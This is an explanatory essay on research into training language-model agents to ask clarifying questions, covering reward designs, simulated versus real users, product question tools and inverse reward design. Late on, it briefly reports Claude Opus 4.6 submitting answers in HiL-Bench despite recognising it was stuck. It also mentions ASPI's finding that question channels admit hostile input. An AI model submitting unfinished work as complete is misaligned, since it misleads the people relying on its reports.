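GPT-4 interviewed people in the GATE study because the researchers prompted it to. Without such a prompt, chat models usually answer at once, and their training is a likely reason. In ordinary preference training, a rater reads a conversation and compares several possible replies, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind raters choose. The rater doesn't see how the conversation would have continued, so a clarifying question looks like a delay compared with a complete answer.

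Suppose 100 raters read "delete the old log files". Sixty take it to mean files older than 30 days, and forty take it to mean files older than a year. They compare a command that deletes everything older than 30 days with the question "Older than 30 days, or older than a year?" The sixty will probably choose the command because it does exactly what they wanted, so it wins the vote. But the command is wrong for the other forty, and the question would have led to the right command for all 100.

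*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) offers this explanation as speculation, and the direct evidence for it is limited. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Shaikh and colleagues, who found that preference training was associated with fewer follow-up questions. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asked about such choices first. A language model rating each reply's helpfulness preferred the code, although that conversation ended with a wrong program and the other with a correct one. This is a single case with an automatic rater, but the rater made the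 mistake that the explanation predicts.

### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi propose that raters judge a question only after they have answered it and seen the model's next reply. Each rater then records whether the conversation produced what they wanted. In the log-file example, the question would score 100% and the command 60%, so training would favour the question. If all 100 raters had meant 30 days, both would score 100%, and the tie would go to the direct answer.

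This rule barely penalizes asking. A question that helps one person in 100 ranks above an answer that was right for the other 99, even though those 99 now have to reply to the question.

The researchers tested the idea on trivia questions from AmbigQA and a related dataset. The raters were simulated users, one for each correct answer to a question. The researchers first fine-tuned small models from 2023 and 2024 on example clarifying questions written by GPT-4. Each model then produced six candidate questions per query, and the researchers trained it to favour the better one in each pair. In one version, the better question was the one that led more of the simulated users to their answer. In another, it was the one that scored higher on an existing reward model, a program that predicts human ratings, trained on 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The table shows F1 scores for the final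 answers.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Decides whether to ask, ranked by the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

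Ranking questions by the answers they later led to improved the models by 5.0 to 6.9 points over learning from examples alone. Ranking them with the reward model added at most 2.4 points and made Llama 3 slightly worse. Ratings of single replies are therefore a poor guide to which question is useful. But the reward model only compared questions with other questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether raters prefer an answer over a question.

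Asking also helped on questions with only one correct answer, where there should have been nothing to clarify. With Llama 2, the gain over answering at once was 12.9 points on these questions and 11.4 points on ambiguous ones. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarification can help a model find correct answers in general. But the simulated user saw the target answer before replying, so its replies may have given hints. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating it. Real users who don't know the answer couldn't give such hints, so the gains with them would probably be smaller.

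The models also learned little about when to ask. The version of Llama 2 that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56% of the questions it was given. Its choices agreed with human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices made at the same rate. It was somewhat better at judging whether its own immediate answer would be adequate, and was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices.

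### STaR-GATE: practising on invented people

Zhang and colleagues' method needs questions with known answers. Andukuri and colleagues wanted to train a model to ask about personal preferences, where the right answer depends on the user. They collected 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, and had GPT-4 invent 110 people. One of them, Zara, is an astrophysicist who lives at a research facility in the Andes. The training has five steps:

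1. GPT-4 reads the request and the description of the person, and writes an ideal answer. For Zara's job interview, it told her to brush up on her latest research.
2. The model in training, Mistral 7B, sees only the request. It holds ten conversations, each with up to three questions, with another model that plays Zara.
3. The researchers measure how probable the original Mistral model considers the ideal answer after each conversation, and keep the conversation that makes it most probable.
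4. The current model writes its own answer at the end of that conversation.
5. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the winning questions and the answers from step 4. They then repeat the process with the new model and a different set of requests and people.

If $t$ is the request, $g$ the ideal answer and $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$ the conversations, the third step chooses

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s_i} \log p(g \mid t, s_i)$$

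Asking about Zara's job makes advice about her research easier to predict, so that question is likely to be chosen over one about her sailing. Nobody rates the questions themselves, so a question can't be rejected just because it looks unhelpful.

GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72% of about 300 comparisons after two rounds of training. Most of this improvement seems to come from better answers, not better questions. Andukuri and colleagues also had the original model write both answers, one based on the trained model's questions and the other on its own. GPT-4 then preferred the answer based on the trained model's questions only 57% of the time, and 50% after a third round. They suggest that the original model may have been unable to use the extra information, but in that case better questions help little on their own.

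The fourth step was essential. When the researchers trained the model only on questions, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal answers instead of its own, it learned to make up facts about the user, because those answers contained details that never came up in the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues tried a similar criterion on their trivia questions, ranking each clarifying question by how probable it made the correct answers. This method scored 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than checking whether the model gave those answers. A request like Zara's has no single correct answer to check, so probability may be the best measure available.

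### CollabLLM: counting the user's time

STaR-GATE limits the number of questions but doesn't charge for them. Wu and colleagues included the user's effort in the reward. For each possible reply, their system simulates how the conversation might continue, scores the whole conversation, and averages over several simulations:

$$\text{reward} = \text{average of } \big[\text{success} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{engagement}\big]$$

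The measure of success depends on the task, for example whether a program passes its tests. Tokens are the pieces of text that the user has to read and write, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each one. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A clarifying question may not produce any success at first, but it gets credit if it improves the next few turns.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to work with a simulated user on writing documents, coding and solving mathematics problems. They compared the trained model with the original model, and with the original model given a prompt encouraging questions.

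| Model | Documents (similarity to target) | Programs that pass | Mathematics answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Prompted to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the prompted model; the absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. CollabLLM also produced less text per conversation. On the document task, a model trained with the same three ingredients but without simulated future turns did worse, which is good evidence that simulating them helps.

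The human study is more encouraging. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted model, which often asked unnecessary questions. Among CollabLLM's users, 56.9% rated their document's quality in the highest band, compared with 39.3% for the original model.

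Only the people who wrote the documents rated their quality. Participants also had to continue for at least eight turns, which may have favoured an assistant with more to discuss. One participant complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the model they had trained on programming would also ask for clarification more often on a different task. They gave it questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%.

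The effect on users depends on how common ambiguity is. If 10 questions in 100 are ambiguous, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 5 of those and about 25 of the 90 clear ones, so more than 80% of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The original model would ask for clarification on about 2 ambiguous questions and 9 clear ones, so its unnecessary share would also be more than 80%. For a user with mostly clear questions, training would therefore nearly triple the number of clarifying questions while leaving the unnecessary share about the same.

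### Rewarding each question in HiL-Bench

The methods so far train chat models to ask near the start of a conversation. Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent, Qwen3 32B, to ask during a task, using HiL-Bench's planted gaps. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high reward. They trained the model separately on database and programming tasks, with 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each.

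The agent earns 0.3 for each question that targets a planted gap and loses 0.1 for each question that is irrelevant or repeats one it has already resolved. At the end, it receives the share of gaps it found. For a task with four gaps, this gives:

| Behaviour | Questions | Share of gaps found | Total reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four useful questions | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 100% |
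| Two useful questions | 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 67% |
| Four useful questions among twenty | 1.2 − 16 × 0.1 = −0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| No questions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Precise questions earn the most, but an agent that asks indiscriminately still does better than one that stays silent. After finding all four gaps, it could waste 21 questions and still come out ahead. We can also work out when one more question pays. If it has a probability $p$ of hitting a new gap, it is worth

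$$0.3p + 0.25p - 0.1(1 - p) = 0.65p - 0.1$$

on average, which is positive when $p$ is above about 15%. An agent that maximises this reward would therefore ask questions of which five out of six are likely to be useless.

In HiL-Bench, it is reasonable for an agent that asks nothing to earn the least, because it can hardly ever pass. The table understates the case for asking too much. The agent that asks twenty questions has everything it needs to finish the task, yet the agent that asks two good questions earns almost twice as much, even though it will fail.

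A penalty of 0.55 would raise the break-even probability from 15% to 50%. But early in training, when most of the model's questions miss, a penalty that large could teach it to stop asking. Elfeki and colleagues chose the smaller penalty to encourage the model to explore. They could perhaps have raised it later, once the questions had improved.

A more serious problem is that training includes no tasks with complete instructions, so the model can't learn that asking no questions is sometimes best. Adding such tasks would address this without changing the reward values.

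Elfeki and colleagues report that recall, precision and pass@3 all rose on the held-out tasks, for both databases and programming. Training didn't reward the model for solving the task, so the higher pass@3 suggests the model could already use the answers to its questions once it had them. The model trained only on databases also asked better questions in programming tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. With 30 test tasks per set, one task changes pass@3 by 3.3 percentage points, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

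### Rewarding information about the user's goal

HiL-Bench's reward needs a list of gaps. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* needs only a written statement of what the user wants. A team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Jilin University used it to train a "clarifier", a small model that watches an agent work and can put a question to the user after each tool call. The reward is the amount by which the exchange makes the true goal more probable:

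$$R = \frac{1}{L}\Big[\log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{history}, \text{question}, \text{answer}) - \log P(\text{goal} \mid \text{history})\Big]$$

Here, $L$ is the length of the goal in tokens. The probabilities come from the clarifier, which receives the goal only when the system calculates the reward. If the clarifier asks no questions, the two terms are equal and the reward is 0. An irrelevant exchange can make the goal less predictable, which makes the reward negative.

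The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 during the first 200 training steps. With natural logarithms, this makes each token of the goal about 16% more probable. A whole goal of 40 tokens becomes $e^{40 \times 0.15} = e^6$, or about 400, times as probable.

Like any measure of information gain, the reward ignores how much harm a wrong guess would do.

The team had the simulated user give details only when a question was specific and relevant. If it had revealed the goal in reply to any vague question, the clarifier would have earned a high reward without learning to ask anything specific.

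The clarifier, Qwen3 1.7B, was trained on conversations with customers of a simulated shop, then tested on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent carrying out the tasks was Qwen3 8B.

| Clarifier | Shop tasks solved | Airline tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
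| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |
| None, full information | 20% | 16% | 0 |

The most reliable result is that the trained clarifier asked less than a third as many questions as the untrained one without solving fewer tasks. Its effect on success is harder to establish because the gain is only two tasks in the shop and one and a half for the airline. Even giving the agent full information raised its average success rate only from 15.4% to 18%, so it failed most tasks for reasons that clarifying questions could not fix.

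The clarifier trained on the goal's probability after the answer uses the same reward without the second term, which should make no difference. During training, the clarifier writes several candidate questions at the same point in the conversation, and only how far each question's reward is above or below the group's average matters. The second term is the same for every question in the group, so it cancels out. Yet the two versions differ by 7.3 percentage points on the airline tasks. Either the software treated silence differently in the two versions, or results vary that much between training runs. If they do vary that much, most of the other differences in the table could also be due to chance.

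Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. The largest gain was with DeepSeek-V3.2, from 33.3% to 39.7%, but an untrained 8B clarifier reached 39.6% with the same agent. Here too, training mainly reduced the number of questions. The trained clarifier asked 0.7 per task, compared with 2.7 for the untrained one.

*CLAIM* (2026) selects clarifying questions for training without requiring the user's goal, so it works for requests where nobody has recorded the right answer. It groups a model's possible answers by meaning, measures how spread out they are before and after a clarifying exchange, and selects the question that reduces the spread most as a training example. However, a question can score well by making the model confident in a wrong answer, and a reward based on the true goal would penalise such a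 question.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026) report in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* that tracking uncertainty separately for each argument of a tool call also lets a model learn from fewer training examples.

### A general skill, or habits that suit the training?

Because their model's training transferred between databases and programming, Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself, rather than rules specific to one field. The transfer does rule out some narrow explanations, since a model that had only learned to ask which database column to use would not have improved at programming.

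But in both sets, every task has several gaps and the same simulated user answers only narrow questions, so a model could improve on both just by learning this pattern. Testing the trained model on a mix of complete and incomplete tasks could separate these explanations. If it had learned to recognise missing information, it would ask much less on the complete ones. CollabLLM's results on clear and ambiguous questions come closest to such a test, and they show a large increase in asking on both.

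STaR-GATE's win rate fell from 72% with the model that had played the user in training to 65% with a second model and no more than 62% with a third. Some of the advantage was therefore specific to one simulated user, though the replacements may also have been worse at simulating a user. Andukuri and colleagues recommend training with several simulated users.

Training with strict simulated users may discourage agents from asking useful broad questions. HiL-Bench rewards agents for asking about one detail at a time, which is often good practice. But its simulated user would probably call "Is there anything I should leave alone?" irrelevant, even though a developer could answer it with a rule that the agent had no reason to suspect.

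Training on HiL-Bench also can't teach an agent to ask about limits that don't affect whether it finishes the task, such as the rule about the audit logs, because every gap planted in the benchmark makes the task fail if it isn't filled. The information-gain reward could teach this if somebody wrote the limit into the goal. A question that led the user to mention the audit logs would then make the goal more probable and earn a reward, even though the agent could have cleared the disk without asking.

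## Questions put to real people

Rewarding an agent for useful questions does little good if the people who later receive them can't or won't answer. HiL-Bench's simulated user returns the exact missing fact or the words "irrelevant question". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a similar simulated user, which answers in one sentence, strictly from the hidden intent, or dismisses the question as irrelevant.

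A developer who is asked "Older than 30 days, or older than a year?" might not see the question until the next day. They might reply "the usual", misremember the company's retention policy, or realise that they haven't decided. If an agent needs four answers and a person gives a correct, usable reply to 90% of questions, even an agent that asks perfectly will get all four in only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$ of runs, unless it follows up. But people can also be more helpful than the program. When asked a question that HiL-Bench would reject, a developer might still volunteer a useful instruction, such as "No, but leave the audit logs alone."

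### Customers played by people and by models

The best evidence on this difference comes from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes flights or handles returns while a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people. They kept the same agent (GPT-5.2) and automatic scoring. They ran all 165 tasks three times, each with a different group of participants, and also had 31 language models play the customer on the same tasks.

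The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose models it did better, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Zhou and colleagues describe simulated customers as an "easy mode", and their counts suggest why:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
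| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The counts are approximate because they rely on word lists and text patterns. For clarifying questions, the most important difference between real and simulated customers is how much information they volunteer. A real customer may give only a first name and say they need help with a return. A simulated customer often supplies the full name, email address, order number and date in one message, which leaves the agent little to ask about.

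Making the simulation more realistic was hard. Zhou and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings into a similarity score out of 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model scored 76.0. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its behaviour became more like theirs, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate people or play characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

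The success rates depend on an automatic check of the final database. Participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check were successful, and that 33% of those that passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. With a success rate of 63.6%, this means that participants disagreed with the check in nearly half of the conversations. Participants can also be wrong, since they may not notice that the agent changed the wrong booking. But an agent tuned to pass the check could still leave many people dissatisfied.

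Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated customers can also make an agent look worse than it is. They used GPT-4o as the agent and chose 18 of the retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five, so its average was 50% by construction. With participants in the United States, its average was 45.2%. The simulation had erred in both directions, and the errors partly cancelled out in the average. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

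The result for the hardest tasks is probably partly due to chance. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time will fail it five times in a row in about one case in six, so a set of tasks chosen because the agent always failed them will include some that it failed by chance. The fall from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance, though it is based on only three tasks.

Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. When the customers were people, they blamed the user for 62% of the failures and the agent for 24%. When the customers were simulated, they blamed the user for 40% and the agent for 49%. The failures with people included ambiguous statements, misunderstandings and instructions that the person only partly followed. A team that tests only with simulated customers would see more agent errors than user errors, and might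 never learn that the agent needs to check whether it has understood the person.

The same agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 people in that age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A benchmark with one simulated customer gives a single success rate for everyone, and that rate depends on which model simulates the customer. With the same agent, it ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% over the full set of 115 retail tasks.

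In both studies, people knew what they wanted because the researchers had given them a written brief. The gap is presumably wider for someone who is still deciding. The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that developers have expectations they never state and change their minds partway through a task, and argues that better prompts alone won't reproduce this behavior.

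### Developers and their recorded sessions

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to programming. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) compares simulated replies with what developers wrote in 89 recorded programming sessions. Four kinds of simulated user were given the conversation up to each of the developer's replies, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated how closely the simulated reply matched the real one. The averages were 26, 35, 51 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the simulated user had to write three replies in a row, the best average fell to 45.

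The researchers' own design for a simulated user, which records what each developer wanted and what prompted each request, scored highest. The lowest-scoring design just gives a model the full list of the developer's wishes. In 77.5% of its sessions with new agents, that simulated user requested something before the real developer had, so the agent got the missing information without having to ask for it.

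Another design follows a script of the developer's recorded messages, with conditions for sending each one. It revealed requests too early in only 12.9% of sessions. But when the new agent did something the script hadn't foreseen, it tended to accept the result or tell the agent to continue, and it did so at least once in 96% of sessions. This hides a different problem, because an agent that guesses wrongly meets no objection. (A language model assigned these error labels.)

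*SWE-Together (2026)* introduced the scripted design and reports that human annotators could not reliably tell its simulated sessions from real ones. The two findings are compatible because "OK, continue" looks like something a developer would write, even if the developer in question would have objected. The simulated user also can't interrupt the agent or edit files, and it works best when the goals are clear, which limits its use for studying ambiguity.

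*Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents? (2026)* found closer agreement. Of 171 simulated follow-ups, 60% contained everything the real developer had requested, 30% matched in part and 11% had nothing in common with the real message. But the comparison excluded another 39 cases in which the developer, the simulator or both had no substantive follow-up. In some of these, it may be that only one of the two followed up, which matters if the purpose is to learn when an agent needs correcting.

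Replacing simulated users entirely with real people would be slow and expensive. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order. HiL-Bench's 100 private tasks could serve as that smaller set.

### What a question costs the person

Elfeki and colleagues argue, plausibly, that an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand, but this is an extreme case. Measurements with people are scarcer. In the CollabLLM study, people who wrote documents with an assistant prompted to ask questions took longer than those whose assistant had been trained to ask useful ones, so the number of questions is only part of the burden.

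A question is also more of a burden when the person can't answer it. *Asking What Matters (2026)* gives the example of asking a user about the internal state of a cache manager, a part of the software that most users have never seen. The answer might help the agent a great deal, but the user would have to investigate the program to find it. Anyone can respond to a request for "more details", but the reply may not contain the detail the agent needs.

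In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with everyday decisions, each question offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback. People who had answered two questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for people who had answered none. They also spent 60 seconds instead of 81 on the page where they accepted the recommendation or requested changes. Together that is about 46 seconds less per decision, which could easily be more than the time it takes to answer the two questions.

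By that measure, the questions may have been worth the time they took. But people saved some of that time by checking less. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% among people who had answered no questions. A company that measured only satisfaction and time would count this as an improvement, although the person with the wrong smart lock would discover the mistake later.

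Whether multiple choice is less of a burden than open text depends on what the agent needs. Choosing an option is quick, but in GATE's tests with articles, only open questions did significantly better than written descriptions. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of AI interviewers by Hu and colleagues that describes the same trade-off between the relevance of a question, the richness of the answer and the effort of answering. For the log files, two options are probably enough to settle the cutoff, but they're a poor way to find out about audit logs, because the developer can only choose from what the agent has thought of.

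Researchers know less about whether people would rather answer a question early or correct a draft. Zheng and colleagues always asked before giving the recommendation, so they can't compare the two. *SWE-chat (2026)*, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users push back against the agent's output in nearly half of turns, while agents ask for clarification in roughly 3%. Users may correct more often because these agents seldom ask, so the figures don't establish that they prefer correcting.

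A draft has an advantage when the person is undecided, because it's easier to react to something concrete than to state a rule in advance. It is a bad way to find out what someone wants if it takes the agent hours to produce or the person an hour to review. For the logs, the draft can be a dry run, in which the agent takes a few seconds to list the 400 files it would delete. The developer might then notice an audit log that neither of them had thought to mention, but could also miss it among 400 names. Asking about the cutoff first would shorten the list and make the developer less likely to miss it.

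### Question tools in use

In Claude Code and in applications built on the same software, the agent can ask the user clarifying questions with a tool named AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's documentation, the tool is available by default and presents each question with a set of options, sometimes letting the user select several. A programmer who restricts an agent to certain tools, such as those for reading and searching files, has to include AskUserQuestion in the list, or the agent can't ask the user anything.

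In February 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use its agents, based on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its API. According to a summary on the community site of CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers, on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

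Not all of those stops concerned unclear instructions. According to *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, an account of the study by the software vendor Darwin AI, Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), gather diagnostic information (21%) or clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%). In some of those cases, the agent could presumably have asked for that context.

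These are the company's own figures about its own product, and SWE-chat's results are rather different. Anthropic counted how often people stopped the agent while it was working, whereas SWE-chat also covers corrections after the agent has finished a turn. A developer who waits for the result and then writes "no, not those files" hasn't interrupted the agent, but an earlier question might have prevented the mistake. Claude Code can therefore ask more often than people interrupt it and still ask much less often than people need to correct it.

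Anthropic's figures also suggest that experienced users are less likely to be watching when a question arrives. According to CFA UK's summary, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's interpretation is that new users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This approach depends on the person noticing the problem in time.

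OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome and that, in the company's coding agent Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. A slow answer should then cause less delay, provided that the agent judges correctly which work is independent. For example, an agent waiting to hear the cutoff for old logs can start on a date format without having to redo it later, but if it writes the deletion script first, it may have to start again.

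Astra's score of 65.3% on HiL-Bench in October 2026 is a partial independent check. But the benchmark uses a simulated user that replies immediately, so the score doesn't measure how well the model handles a delay or whether people find its questions worth answering.

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, May 2026) found that asking also creates a security risk, because it opens another channel through which hostile input can reach the agent.

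### When nobody answers

Products differ in what their agents do when a question goes unanswered. Anthropic's agent pauses until the application returns a response, according to the Chinese edition of the company's guide for programmers, *處理審批和使用者輸入* ("Handling approvals and user input"). OpenAI says that without a reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. When a program runs the agent from Cursor, a coding tool, locally through Cursor's developer kit, the software hides the agent's questions and declines them automatically, according to a reply in the user forum thread *Cursor python sdk use*.

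If an automatic refusal says "The user declined to answer", the agent may conclude that the user has no preference, when in fact nobody has seen the question. That misreading is worse than getting no reply, so the harness should tell the agent whether the user declined or never saw the question. The person who started the Cursor thread described a reasonable fallback, in which the agent listed the unresolved points in its plan under "Pending your confirmation", where someone reading the plan can still settle them before the agent acts.

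Whether an agent should wait for an answer depends on how much harm the delay would do compared with the best action it could take without one. In the earlier example, deleting only the files older than a year took up six minutes of the developer's time on average, so waiting makes sense if the delay and the reply together would take up less. An overnight wait may take up none if the disk has plenty of space. If the agent can archive the files instead, which would take up at most one minute, it has little reason to wait even until lunch.

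If the disk will fill up within two hours and the developer is asleep, waiting could bring down the server. The agent could move just enough files to another disk to keep the server running, starting with those older than a year, and leave a list of what it moved and where. It still shouldn't delete anything without permission. If it has no other disk and no way to reach someone else, it should stop, report that the work is unfinished and say what it needs. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

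An agent can also state its default in the question: "I'll move everything older than 30 days to the archive at nine tomorrow unless you tell me otherwise." A developer who agrees doesn't need to reply. But a developer on holiday won't reply either, so this is acceptable only for actions they can undo when they return. The agent can use silence to help choose between two harmless readings of a request, but not as permission to delete something permanently or move the audit logs.

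Benchmarks would have to change their scoring to reward this behaviour. In AM-Bench, for example, stopping to ask counted the same as failing to finish. A test of how agents handle unanswered questions would need to credit the work the agent completed safely, leaving the rest untouched, and a report that lets the person resume the task without working out what happened.

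## Asking the user compared with scenarios designed in advance

An agent that asks about the log files in the middle of a task interrupts the developer, who may be asleep. The people who build the agent could settle some questions before anyone uses it. They would list the goals the agent might pursue, construct situations in which those goals call for different actions, and have a person judge or demonstrate the right action in each. Such a situation is called an offline scenario.

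For "delete the old log files", suppose the candidates are the three readings below. Each row is a possible scenario.

| File | "Older than 30 days" | "Older than a year" | "Left over from the old server" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years old, from the old server | Delete | Delete | Delete |
| 60 days old, from the new server | Delete | Keep | Keep |
| Two years old, from the new server | Delete | Delete | Keep |

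The person's judgement about the two-year-old file from the old server is useless, because all three goals imply the same answer. Their judgement about the 60-day-old file distinguishes the 30-day reading from the other two. If they would keep that file, their judgement about the two-year-old file from the new server shows which of the other two is right. In general, $k$ yes-or-no judgements can distinguish at most $2^k$ goals. Ten judgements could distinguish 1,024, but only if someone finds situations that split the remaining candidates in half each time.

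All three candidates treat audit logs like any other file, so no scenario that separates them will reveal the rule about audit logs.

### A written goal as evidence of what its author wants

Much of this work comes from reinforcement learning, where designers usually state the goal as a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers write the formula with particular situations in mind. In their example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her reward function works well on maps of grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought to penalise, and drives through it.

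Inverse reward design treats Alice's formula as evidence of what she wants, not as a definition of it. The method assumes that designers tend to choose formulas that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind:

$$P(\text{written reward} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto e^{\beta \times (\text{average true value of the resulting behaviour in training})}$$

A larger $\beta$ means the robot trusts the designer's skill more. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer the true reward from the written one. On a map without lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice's formula is equally good evidence for both, so the robot remains unsure about lava.

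That uncertainty must also affect the robot's plans. Suppose the robot loses one point per step, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one square of lava, and the detour takes nine steps and avoids lava. The lava is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −10 points. On average the direct route scores −5 and the detour −9, so a robot that plans for the average drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst of the three values. The direct route then scores −15, so the robot takes the detour.

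In simulated grid worlds, this reliably kept the robot away from lava when it had a sensor for each type of terrain. It also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and Alice had defined the reward on those readings. The robot did worse when her reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and targets. It then had to find a reward on its raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and work out how uncertain that reward was. The researchers chose the reward functions themselves, so the experiments don't test the method on the mistakes human designers make.

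Suppose a developer tests the rule "delete files older than 30 days" on a folder that contains only new files and two-year-old ones. The rule "delete files older than a year" would have given the same result on that folder. An agent using inverse reward design would hesitate to delete a 60-day-old file, even though the written rule covers it. It would also hesitate to delete audit logs if the test folder had none and the agent could tell them apart from other files. Few of the other methods give an agent a reason to be careful about a limit that nobody has mentioned.

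The disadvantage is that the agent becomes cautious about everything new. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. They expect that solving this will depend mainly on follow-up questions to the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed such questions. In its example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight, but she forgets about overnight flights because her assistant never wrongly picked one in testing. It correctly chose a $7 nonstop daytime flight, but that choice doesn't reveal whether she would accept a cheaper overnight flight. The system therefore offers her two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the best flight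 available, but when she prefers the $8 one, the system learns that overnight flights bother her more than paying an extra $2.

The system chooses each set of options by expected information gain, the measure that BED-LLM later used for 20 Questions. In tests with simulated designers, small sets of randomly chosen options led to better decisions in new environments than the original method after as few as five queries. Choosing the options by information gain improved the results further. For the logs, the agent could similarly ask the developer whether it would be worse to lose a needed 60-day-old file or to keep a useless one. The answer would help the agent decide when a question is worthwhile.

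However, this method can't learn about a feature that is absent from the training environment. If Alice's tests had included no overnight flights, no choice between reward functions would have revealed her dislike of them until the designers added one.

### Choosing the situation

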